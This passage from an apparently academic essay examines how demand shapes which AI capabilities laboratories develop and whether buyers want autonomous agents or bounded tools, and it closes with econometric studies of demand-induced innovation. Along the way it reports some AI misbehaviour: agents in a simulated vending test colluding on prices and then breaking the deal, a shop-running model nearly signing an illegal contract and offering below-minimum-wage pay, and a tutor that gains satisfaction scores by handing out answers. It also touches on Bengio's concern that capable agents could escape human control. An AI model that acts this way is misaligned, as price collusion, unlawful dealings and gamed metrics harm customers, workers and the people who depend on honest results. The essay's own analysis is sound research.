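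Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to check. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because hard-to-check benchmarks seldom become popular.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, try to measure trainability across the whole economy. They had a language model judge how feasible it would be to build a reinforcement learning environment for each of 17,951 tasks from O*NET, the US government database that describes occupations by their tasks. Tasks that require a body, 44% of the total, score zero. Each remaining task gets a score out of 100, which averages its ratings on eight properties, including how someone could verify the result and how easily software could simulate the setting.

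Computer and mathematical occupations have the highest mean score, 56.1. Office and administrative support, which includes customer service representatives, has 53.2. The small gap is a reason to doubt the assumption that service skills cost twice as much as software, although much of the group's work is clerical and involves little conversation. At equal cost, software would still come first, with 12.5 against 7.6 for the two services combined. Mental health counsellors and family therapists score only 5 to 7 points above the median occupation. Executives have the lowest average of any seniority level, which is consistent with a high cost for strategy.

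The ranking barely changes when other language models do the judging, but the models could share the same mistakes. Nobody has yet compared the scores with the cost of training AI for these jobs.

The index also helps separate ease of training from demand. Data entry keyers score highest of the 894 occupations, at 76. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 127,080 of them, earning $43,310 on average, so their wage bill is about $5.5 billion, or one forty-fifth of software developers'. If laboratories chose what to develop first by ease of training alone, they should have put at least as much early effort into data entry as into software. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink similarly note that low pay weakens the business case for automating some of the jobs that are easiest for AI to learn.

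### Measurability-biased technical change

Economists have often described recent technology as skill-biased, meaning that it raised the pay of educated workers relative to others. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI is bringing "measurability-biased technical change" instead. In their account, a task's exposure to automation depends on whether someone can measure it, however much education it used to require. Preparing a complicated tax return, which takes training but has written rules and a correct answer, would be more exposed than settling a frightened child, which takes no degree but is much harder to reduce to data.

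Their model gives each task two costs. In simplified form, they are

```
cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)
cost to verify   = expert's wage × time until the result is known / expert's experience
```

Complexity here is roughly the number of things one would have to measure to know the right answer. The cost to automate falls as computing power and data grow, but the cost to verify depends on human experts, whose number and experience grow slowly. If the result of a decision takes a year to appear instead of a day, verifying it costs 365 times as much. More experienced experts can judge sooner, but they also charge more.

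A firm will want to automate a task if doing so costs less than the wage, and it can check the result if verification fits its budget. Fixing a small bug usually meets both conditions. Planning entry into a foreign market may meet only the first, because a model can write the plan in minutes but the firm must wait years to learn whether it was good. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use AI for such work anyway, because the savings are immediate and any damage comes later or falls on others. The difficulty of checking would then limit the quality of strategic AI more than its sales.

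In these models, verification also explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code found buyers first. People could judge the output in seconds. Training needs automatic checks, however, and everyday conversation is hard to grade automatically, so chatbots were easy to sell while they were still hard to train.

The theory also implies that as AI masters measurable work, competition should push the price of that work down towards the cost of the computing power. Developers may then keep the smallest share of the value on the capabilities that are cheapest to develop. In the worked example, a share of 3% was enough to make software lose its lead. This would give laboratories a reason to move on to work that is harder to check, and to pay for the data and expert records that make it checkable.

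*Some Simple Economics of AGI* is theoretical and does not estimate how large any of these effects are. Its central claim also risks being true by definition. Once someone finds a way to measure a check, for example with a test that runs automatically, that check becomes ordinary automatable work in the model. To test the theory, researchers would need to score tasks for measurability in advance and then see which ones AI learned first. An index like the one by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink would make that possible.

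### How workers choose their tools

Wage bills measure what employers spend, but a worker may have little use for a tool that does the largest part of the job. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models the decision of a single worker with limited time. Using an AI tool takes some of that time because the worker has to give instructions and review the results. The tool performs tasks in a fixed mix, called its direction, such as three parts code to one part tests.

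What matters to the worker is the shadow price of each task, which is how much more the worker could produce if a little more of that task were done at no cost in time. This can differ greatly from how the worker spends the day. In one version of the model, the shadow price of a task is proportional to

```
(importance of the task to the job / worker's skill at it)^(1/flexibility)
```

where flexibility covers both how easily the worker can switch tasks and how far the job allows one task to replace another. Take a developer for whom code and tests are equally important, but who is four times as skilled at writing code. With flexibility at 2, a little more testing is worth twice as much as a little more code. A tool that writes tests may be the better purchase, even if the developer spends most of the day on code.

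The worker adopts a tool if

```
capability × cos(angle) > value of the worker's own time
```

Capability is how much the tool gets done per hour of supervision. The angle measures how far the tool's mix of tasks is from the worker's shadow prices. Its cosine falls from 1 at 0 degrees, where the match is perfect, to 0 at 90 degrees, where no amount of capability makes the tool worth using.

If the worker's time is valued at 1, the worker adopts no tool with a capability of 0.99. At 1.01, the worker adopts any tool within 8 degrees of the shadow prices, and at 1.10 any tool within 25 degrees. The range widens fastest just above 1, and going from 1.50 to 1.51 adds only a third of a degree. A small upgrade can therefore open up many new uses for a tool that was almost good enough, while a much larger upgrade to an established tool may change little.

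Just above the adoption threshold, a worker may use the tool for only a few minutes a day. At a second, higher threshold, the tool takes over completely. Koren and colleagues expect early adoption in flexible work, such as software and consulting, which they also think is more likely to reach full use. They expect rigid work, such as medicine and aviation, to spend longer between the two thresholds.

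The model implies that an occupation's exposure to AI will be a poor guide to who uses it, because two people with the same job title can have different shadow prices. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative survey of American workers and finds that exposure scores explain only part of adoption. That fits the model, though differences in employers' rules or workers' habits would produce the same result.

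### When demand follows capability

The thresholds make sales a misleading guide to what people want. Suppose two markets would each be worth $10 billion a year to a developer with a good enough product. In software, AI is just above the threshold for many workers and brings in $2 billion. In tutoring, it is just below the threshold and brings in almost nothing. A laboratory that divides its training budget in proportion to revenue would put nearly all of it into software, and that choice would seem right based on next year's sales, even though a small improvement in tutoring might have opened a market of the same size.

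Other mechanisms make the early lead grow. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step in a workflow when it already carries out the steps next to it. A company whose coding agent writes the code will soon want it to run the tests and update the documentation too, so demand grows for tasks next to those AI already does. In the model by Koren and colleagues, each tool a worker adopts also means that the next one must be better to be worth adopting, because the worker's time has become more productive and diverting it sacrifices more output.

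Using AI may also change its users. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people who hand more work to AI when it outperforms them, which can cause their own skill to settle at a lower level. Improving the AI can strengthen this loop, so that people who would have kept their skills with a weaker system lose them. A programmer who is out of practice has more use for a coding agent than before, so past use of the agent would create part of the demand for it.

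These effects resemble path dependence in Acemoglu's model, where an early lead can decide which technology wins, but they are less certain to lock in a lead in AI. Capabilities developed for software can transfer to tutoring and lift it over its threshold without anyone aiming for that. Falling prices in a crowded market give laboratories a reason to look elsewhere, and a start-up with no coding business to protect can try the neglected market first. Laboratories can also look for demand that their sales figures miss by studying requests that a model handles badly or that users give up on.

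The feedback loop makes the evidence harder to interpret. If revenue from coding and skill at coding rise together, either one could be driving the other. Separating the two effects requires a change in demand that AI progress did not cause.

### Predictions for the three kinds of capability

The models predict that laboratories will invest earliest and most heavily in agentic capability, beginning with software. Investment should then spread to office work that is both well paid and easy to check. Jobs such as data entry are easier to check but have small wage bills, so laboratories should invest less in them directly, and agents should get better at them mainly through transfer from other tasks. As competition lowers the price of short tasks, laboratories should move towards longer ones, which fewer rivals can complete. Laboratories' use of their own agents would push them in the same direction.

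The models predict that strategic capability will attract interest early, because companies spend so much on managers' wages, but become reliable late. Much of the investment would probably go into making decisions checkable, through simulated markets and detailed records of companies' decisions and their results. Until decisions can be checked this way, most products would probably offer advice and leave the decision to a manager. Some firms will probably rely on the advice before there is good evidence for it. Adoption could also be abrupt, since a modest fall in cost or a small gain in quality might make strategic AI worth using in many firms at once. If simulated practice became cheap and laboratories still showed little interest in strategic capability, that would count against the demand explanation.

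Interpersonal service skills should develop at different times. Text-based customer service should come early, because companies already pay for it and can count how many problems an agent resolves. Conversation and companionship should reach many users at little cost as a by-product of pretraining, well before laboratories spend much on training for them. Hands-on care should come last, however large the need. The share of the work open to AI is smaller still where buyers prefer a human provider. Products in this group should improve fastest at whatever developers can measure. Catalini and colleagues give the example of a tutor that earns high satisfaction scores by giving pupils the answers, so they learn less.

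## Whether buyers want autonomous agents or bounded services

Years before today's agents went on sale, writers on AI risk disagreed about whether companies would want machines that act on their own or ones that do a set job and stop. The answer affects what laboratories train for. A model sold to give advice needs to give good answers, but one sold to carry out tasks must also learn to use tools, recover from mistakes and keep working for hours. If customers also want to hand over decisions about goals, budgets and competitors, laboratories have a reason to train for strategy.

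### The argument that commerce favours agents

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a researcher on philanthropy, suggested that advanced AI could remain a "tool". His example was Google Maps, which compares routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Like a tool, an agent works out which action would best serve some aim, but it then takes that action instead of just displaying it.

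Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) replies that agents would drive such tools out of the market, partly because people slow machines down. If a human approver accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. The approver also accounts for a larger share of the delay as the software gets faster. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to write a report and a manager takes one hour to check it. Skipping the check cuts the total from ten hours to nine. If a faster AI writes the report in six minutes, skipping the check cuts the total from 66 minutes to six.

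Human checks can also stop helping. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors that the opposing program could exploit, even a click on the wrong square.

Acting also yields better information. A medical trial that researchers can stop early often needs only a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would, and an AI that chooses its own data has a similar advantage. Branwen argues that an agent with enough experience to know when acting is pointless should never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose not to act. Companies and armies that use agents would therefore beat those that use tools. Branwen concedes that law and the fear of rare disasters might slow adoption, "but the pressure will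 always be there".

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers systems that plan towards objectives and understand the world well enough to see what power over people and resources would do for them. This kind of planning seems useful for many tasks people want done, such as selling a product or running an experiment, especially where there is little room for trial and error. But Carlsmith notes that translation and many other valuable tasks don't seem to need it, and that people have often been wrong in predicting that AI would need the abilities humans use for a task.

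Carlsmith gives usefulness the most weight, but he also thinks agents might spread because they are the cheapest thing to build. Training one general agent and adapting it could cost less than automating tasks one by one. He compares this to a market where the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood. People will buy them even if they would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Likewise, agents could sell well because customers want finished work, whether or not they want autonomy.

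### The argument for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler takes the opposing view. He argues that customers value AI for particular services, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. No single service needs every ability, and automated research could develop new services as customers ask for them. A company can also test separate components, compare them with competitors' versions and reuse the good ones. Drexler therefore concludes that the practical incentives to build one general agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended aims "appear surprisingly weak".

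Drexler expects companies and governments to hand over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence or financial trading. Strategic decisions usually leave time to think. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a plan that people approve in advance can still include very fast responses. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps by more powerful people who have stopped trusting them. This could happen in a company, where the board can replace a chief executive who keeps losing to more automated rivals.

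Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that buyers want machines that pursue goals very strongly. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines a range of machines that keep a room at 68 degrees, from an ordinary thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to secure the temperature. Systems between these extremes usually bring about what their users want but don't search for strange new ways to do it.

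Users can't state their wishes exactly, so a system that pursues the stated goal harder also does more damage where the statement is wrong. Grace expects buyers to stop choosing more agentic systems when the side effects outweigh the extra work done. Employers often similarly prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. The market would still settle on more agency than is best for society, because some side effects would hurt people other than the buyer.

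Drexler's and Branwen's positions overlap. Drexler counts "stable agent services" among the things people will want, so a coding agent that fixes a bug and stops fits both accounts. They disagree about a system that a company tells to increase profits and then leaves to run.

The boundary between autonomous agents and bounded services is hard to draw. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive with several programs. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combination pursues profit even though no single program does. The company could keep a person in one of these roles, but that person would increasingly delay the rest as the programs became faster.

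### How much autonomy users grant

People now buy AI that acts, such as coding agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laboratories are making AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Grace sketched one possible future in which most demand is for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That scenario no longer fits the market. It is still unclear whether she is right that buyers will want only moderate agency.

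Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers built on its models. Claude Code asks permission before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. Newer users turned it on in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions turned it on in more than 40%. The median stretch of uninterrupted work stayed around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat.

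Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped approving every step and instead intervened when something went wrong. This supports Branwen's point about human time, though the users were still supervising the agent.

Among the customers' own agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, perhaps because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one at a time. The rarity of irreversible actions is consistent with Grace's argument, but it may reflect the type of work more than buyers' caution, since software engineering made up nearly half of the calls and programmers can usually undo a bad edit.

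Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It compares the longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable. The longest turns also grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. This is better evidence, because it suggests that users' trust and habits were changing too.

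Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, separating planning from execution. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

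Users who understood the problem also got more from the agent. Each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests. Anthropic compared similar tasks, but experts may differ from novices in other ways. If knowledge is the cause, companies have a reason to keep people in charge of planning even when they trust the agent.

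The 70% figure probably overstates how much control people keep. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and where people are likely to delegate the most. Planning a piece of software also differs from strategy, because the programmer seldom has to guess how a competitor will respond.

### Models in charge of a shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has run several experiments in which a model controls a business. In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in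 mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again days later.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better software and more shops. Weekly losses became rare. One of the most effective changes was an instruction to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers.

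A second agent acted as chief executive, with less success. Discounts fell by about 80%, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. It shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses, since both ran on the same model. Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money despite the chief executive's decisions.

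The models also came close to breaking the law. They were ready to agree on a price for onions to be delivered later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of theft, the shopkeeper offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Project Vend gives some support to Branwen's claim that acting yields better information, because the model priced goods more realistically once it could research them on suppliers' websites. But Anthropic never gave the model access to a payment system, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. The value of information is a stronger argument for letting agents do research than for letting them spend a company's money, because an owner can let a model search freely while controlling what it spends.

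Andon Labs also runs a simulated version. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model manages a vending business for a simulated year and deals with suppliers that may act in bad faith. Its score is the average of five runs. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported on a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. A real company whose agent agreed on prices with competitors could face prosecution, even if the agent later broke the deal.

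Agents given real businesses to run have had mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a Stockholm café where an agent called Mona received a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. Curiosity about the experiment could explain some of the café's early trade. Another agent, Luna, manages a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a September account by a reporter who found that the shop had no customers and was losing money quickly.

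In August, the shop run by Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Even a company that exists to test autonomous AI kept control of a decision that could have led to a lawsuit.

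None of these trials shows whether companies that delegate more will beat their rivals, because no human manager ran an identical shop for comparison. The simulations by Pan, Yan and their colleagues come closer to testing this. In one, the best model lost to a strategy designed by human experts. In the other, most models failed to beat a fixed rule, though the best ones did. A firm's gain from delegating strategy therefore depends heavily on which model it uses and how good its managers are.

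### Why a firm might keep the decision

A company deciding whether a person should check an AI's decisions can weigh what the check saves against what it costs. In simplified form, the check is worth keeping if

```
chance of catching an error × cost of the error
    >  reviewer's time + cost of delay + damage from wrong corrections
```

Suppose a review costs $50 in a manager's time, other costs are negligible, and the manager would catch an error in 5% of cases. If an error in a code change costs $200 to repair, the review saves $10 on average, less than it costs, so the company should skip it. If an error in a pricing decision costs $100,000, the review saves $5,000 on average. Even if the model were ten times as reliable, the review would still save $500. The company should stop reviewing pricing decisions only when the manager would catch fewer than one error in 2,000.

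With these numbers, Branwen is right about execution and Drexler is right about strategy. The result for strategy could change if managers became worse judges than the model, as human players did in chess. Managers would then catch few errors, and their corrections would do harm. But a chess player learns the result within hours, while a company may wait years to find out whether a strategy worked, so it would take much longer to show that managers were making the decisions worse.

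A company generally has to answer for its contracts and dismissals even if software proposed them, which makes errors more costly. Executives also have a personal reason to keep control, because they would be delegating their own authority. Demand for autonomous strategy may therefore come mainly from owners and from new companies that have no managers to displace. Andon Labs is testing that market. In September 2026 it opened Pion, a platform for handing an entire business to AI agents, as a research preview, according to Ledge.ai's Japanese-language report (2026).

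If people keep the final decision, laboratories still have a reason to improve strategic capability, because a model needs much the same judgement to suggest an excellent plan as to choose one. But they have less incentive to train the model to carry out the plan without asking.

### Whether an AI that does not act could sell

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants developers to build powerful AI without agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities that account for uncertainty about which theory is right. Neither would pursue goals in the world. Bengio and his colleagues favor this design because highly capable agents could escape human control, but the system would also need customers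 or some other source of support.

Scientific research is a promising market for bounded services. If a laboratory experiment takes six months and a scientist needs a day to approve the AI's proposal, removing the scientist saves only about half a percent of the time. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a system can turn its predictions into designs for experiments without being an agent, which would reduce the advantage Branwen saw in agents choosing their own data. Software is a much harder market, because the customer would have to carry out every edit and test that a coding agent now handles alone.

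Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that would block an agent's planned action if it estimated too high a probability of harm. Companies might pay for this because it could replace some of the manager's $50 reviews at lower cost. How much they would pay would depend on how often it blocked harmless actions. A good guardrail would also make companies more willing to delegate risky work to agents, so its commercial success would probably increase demand for them.

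The third proposed use is research on more powerful AI, where the likely customers are the laboratories. They already have their own agents, and a laboratory that gave them up could fall behind one that kept them. Buyers could also turn a Scientist AI into part of an agent. In Karnofsky's terms, they would need only a program that queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then takes that action. The seller would have to prevent this, which would make the product less attractive to anyone who wants work finished. To compete outside slow research and safety checks, a non-agentic system would probably need regulation or strict liability for agents' mistakes.

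## Studies that measure how strongly demand moves innovation

Revenue from coding agents and their skill at coding have risen together, so the trends alone don't show which caused the other. Drug research has the same problem. A good heart drug sells well, so heart disease looks like a large market partly because researchers have already succeeded there. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, add that new drugs compete with old ones and push prices down, so invention can shrink a market as well as enlarge it.

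Economists therefore look for changes in demand with an outside cause, such as an ageing population. They usually report the result as an elasticity of innovation, which is the percentage change in innovation that follows a 1% change in demand. If the elasticity is 0.5, a market that grows by 10% gets about 5% more inventions. (The elasticity of substitution in Acemoglu's model is a different quantity.)

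### Demand and need

Several well-known studies traced the origins of successful innovations and concluded that most were responses to demand. In *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979), David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg objected that these studies counted almost any need as demand, sometimes including a factory's own production problems. By that definition, nearly every useful invention has demand behind it. Needs also explain little about when inventions appear. People wanted a cure for tuberculosis for centuries before researchers discovered streptomycin in the 1940s. Rosenberg had argued in 1969 that technical bottlenecks explain the timing of inventions better than costs do.

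In economics, demand means how much people would buy at each possible price. If a new process halves the cost of making radios and sales double, technology caused the extra sales and demand has not changed. If incomes rise and people buy more radios at the old price, demand has shifted. Mowery and Rosenberg argued that only a shift in demand could support the demand-pull view, and that most of the studies had not looked for one. They still thought demand mattered, alongside what science and engineering made feasible.

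The best reply to these critics came from later research that did measure shifts in demand. A new drug cannot change how many Americans were born in 1955, so if drug companies respond to the ageing of that generation, they are responding to demand. The criticism still applies to a common argument about AI, which treats need as if it were demand. Many people need a tutor or a carer, but a laboratory has little commercial reason to build one until somebody is willing to pay.

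### Drugs and vaccines

In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the American baby boom to study how market size affects drug innovation. They calculated how much people of each age spend on each of 33 categories of drug, then held that pattern fixed as the population and its income changed between 1970 and 2000. Young people use the most antibiotics, for example, while people aged 30 to 60 use the most antivirals. As the baby boomers reached middle age, the potential market for antivirals grew relative to the market for antibiotics, regardless of what chemists discovered.

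When a drug category's potential market, measured only by population and income, grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%. In other data, actual sales also grew by about 4% for each 1% of potential growth. The number of new drugs would therefore be roughly proportional to actual sales, but this is less certain than the main estimate because new drugs may have caused some of the extra sales.

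The number of drugs with a new active ingredient responded most to market size at the time of approval and five years later. Because a drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies anticipate demand 10 to 20 years ahead. The main risk to their method is that science may have happened to advance fastest on the diseases of middle age, but they found similar results after controlling for several scientific factors, including advances in biotechnology.

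Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), studied sudden changes in US policy instead of slow changes in population. A 1986 law protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits, the Centers for Disease Control recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants in 1991, and Medicare began to cover flu vaccination in 1993. All three policies made vaccines against particular diseases more profitable, and none followed a scientific breakthrough. Finkelstein found a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials for the six affected diseases, compared with unaffected diseases. Each extra dollar of expected annual revenue led to about 6 cents of extra annual investment.

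However, Finkelstein found no increase in animal trials or patents. The data on these early stages were poorer, so the study could have missed a small effect. But the simplest reading is that higher demand led companies to test candidates they already had, without prompting much new basic research. All six diseases already had a vaccine, and for most of them Finkelstein estimates that the extra research was socially wasteful, because new products mainly took sales from existing ones.

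Dubois and colleagues found a much smaller response than Acemoglu and Linn. They had sales figures for 14 countries from 1997 to 2007, and used population, national income and deaths from each type of disease to isolate the part of revenue that new drugs had not caused. They estimated an elasticity of 0.23, which means that doubling a market would produce only about 17% more new drugs. Each additional drug would take about $2.5 billion of extra revenue. To explain the small response, they suggest that competition lowers profit margins as a market grows, that companies duplicate one another's research, and that the easiest discoveries run out.

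Many earlier estimates put the elasticity near 0.5. One exception is a study of Medicare Part D, a drug subsidy for older and disabled Americans, which found an elasticity of 2.8. But it counted early clinical trials, many of which never lead to a drug. The subsidy also gave companies more cash immediately, which may have paid for research they already wanted to do. AI revenue could work the same way, since a laboratory can spend its income from coding agents on anything.

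### Energy prices and wages

Oil prices jumped in 1973 for political reasons unrelated to solar panels. Popp's *Lessons From Patents* (2003) reports that solar energy patents, dated by application, rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975. Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that, across 11 energy technologies, a 10% increase in energy prices eventually raised patenting by about 3.5%, with more than half of the effect occurring within five years.

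Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns. Later inventors cited the newer energy patents less often, which suggests there was less left to build on. When Popp replaced his measure of existing knowledge with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce innovation. A study of demand that ignores the state of the science can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. Mowery and Rosenberg had raised a similar concern.

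Everyone in Popp's data faced the same national prices, so other events of the 1970s could have affected the result. A later study of the car industry, which Hémous and Olsen review, assigned each manufacturer its own fuel price, based on the countries where it had previously patented. When that price rose by 10%, the manufacturer filed about 10% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen engines and about 5% fewer on fossil-fuel engines. This is unusually direct evidence that prices can change the direction of research as well as its amount.

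*Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to wages. For example, one maker of packing machines might do 60% of its business in Germany and the rest in the United States, while another does only 20% in Germany. If German wages rise by 5% and American wages stay the same, labour becomes 3% more expensive for the first firm's customers and 1% more expensive for the second's. The researchers can then check whether the first firm starts to patent more automation than the second. They also control for everything that happens in each firm's home country in a given year, so a boom at home cannot produce the result.

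One study used data on 3,236 firms and on wages in 41 countries between 1997 and 2011. It found that a 1% increase in low-skill wages led to between 2% and 5% more automation patents. The same firms' other machinery patents did not respond, so a general rise in invention is unlikely to explain the result. Germany's Hartz labour reforms of 2003–2005 made low-skill labour cheaper, which allowed a test in the opposite direction. Foreign firms that depended more on the German market then produced fewer automation patents than other foreign firms.

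Higher wages for skilled workers reduced automation patents by a similar amount, likely because the machines replaced low-skill workers but needed skilled people to run them. A coding agent replaces some highly paid work, so high wages for programmers might well encourage its development, but these data cannot show that. The University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology* reports that the researchers call for studies of high-skill wages and newer technologies such as AI.

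Studies of immigration give mixed results. Hémous and Olsen describe one that found that after the United States excluded Mexican seasonal workers, patenting increased for the crops that had relied on them. Another found less innovation in the American cities most affected by the immigration quotas of the 1920s. The second study counted inventions of every kind, so the two results are compatible if scarce labour encourages only inventions that replace workers, as Acemoglu's theory implies.

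In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) study how ageing workforces affect robot adoption. Older people are less likely to do manual factory work, so an ageing country runs short of production workers and has more reason to use robots. When the ratio of workers over 56 to younger workers rose by 10 percentage points, a country added about 1.6 more industrial robots per thousand workers. The average increase between 1993 and 2014 was 3 per thousand. Ageing explains about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption.

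Robots might also attract or deter migrants and so change a country's age structure. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predict ageing from past birth rates, and get a similar result. Most of their evidence is about robot purchases, but they also find that ageing countries patent and export more automation technology, with no similar pattern for other technologies. The study is about factories, so it does not show that ageing societies develop machines to care for old people.

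### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What changed | What responded | Response to a 1% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Potential US market | New non-generic drugs | 4% (about 1% for actual sales) |
| Finkelstein | Revenue from vaccines | New vaccines | 2.75%, as Dubois and colleagues report it |
| Dubois and colleagues | Revenue in 14 countries | Drugs with new active ingredients | 0.23% |
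| Popp | US energy prices | Energy patents | 0.35% |
| Car study in Hémous and Olsen | Fuel prices | Clean engine patents | About 1% |
| Car study in Hémous and Olsen | Fuel prices | Fossil-fuel engine patents | About −0.5% |
| Hémous and colleagues | Low-skill wages | Automation patents | 2–5% |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Ageing of the workforce | Industrial robots in use | Not an elasticity: 1.6 robots per thousand workers for 10 points of ageing |

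The estimates differ partly because some studies measure the response to a 1% change in market size and others to a 1% change in wages. A market with 1% more buyers is worth roughly 1% more to an inventor, but a 1% rise in wages can increase the value of a labor-saving machine by far more. A machine that costs $25 for every hour of work it replaces saves $1 an hour for a firm that pays $26. If the wage rises by 1%, to $26.26, the saving rises by 26%, to $1.26. Large wage elasticities are therefore plausible even if inventors respond only moderately to profit.

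Studies that count clinical trials tend to find larger responses than those that count new drugs, because a company can start a trial within about a year but cannot produce a discovery on demand. Even when measured against actual sales, Acemoglu and Linn's figure is about four times that of Dubois and colleagues. The Dubois study covers a more recent period, when new drugs may have been harder to find, and includes countries where prices are lower than in the United States.

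Most of these studies compare a field with its own past, or compare firms within one industry. They show that more demand brings more innovation, but they don't measure how much of one field's lead over another is due to demand. The drug estimates give a rough sense of scale. The wage bill of American software developers is about 1.6 times that of home health and personal care aides. That difference would produce about 60% more innovation in software with an elasticity of 1, and about 12% more with the 0.23 that Dubois and colleagues found. Nobody knows which figure is closer for AI, if either is. If the response is as weak as the lower figure implies, a large lead for software would be hard to explain by its wage bill alone.

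### Police contracts and facial recognition in China

The best causal evidence from the AI industry concerns Chinese facial recognition. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 facial recognition firms, 1,095 of which had won government contracts. A firm that works for a police department may gain access to its surveillance video, which it can use to train better software. One contract in Heilongjiang Province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm can also use the data, or the algorithm trained on it, in a commercial product such as a system that tracks shoppers around a store.

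A police contract brings a firm money, reputation and political connections as well as data, so comparing firms with and without contracts would not isolate the effect of the data. Beraja and colleagues therefore classified contracts as "data-rich" if the police department was in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) with an above-median number of surveillance cameras per person, and "data-scarce" otherwise.

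Their method is a triple-difference design. As an invented example, suppose that firms without a police contract release one more commercial product in a three-year period than in the previous three years. Firms that win a data-scarce contract release three more, and firms that win a data-rich contract release five more. Subtracting the background growth of one leaves an effect of two products for a data-scarce contract and four for a data-rich one. The difference of two products is the part associated with richer data.

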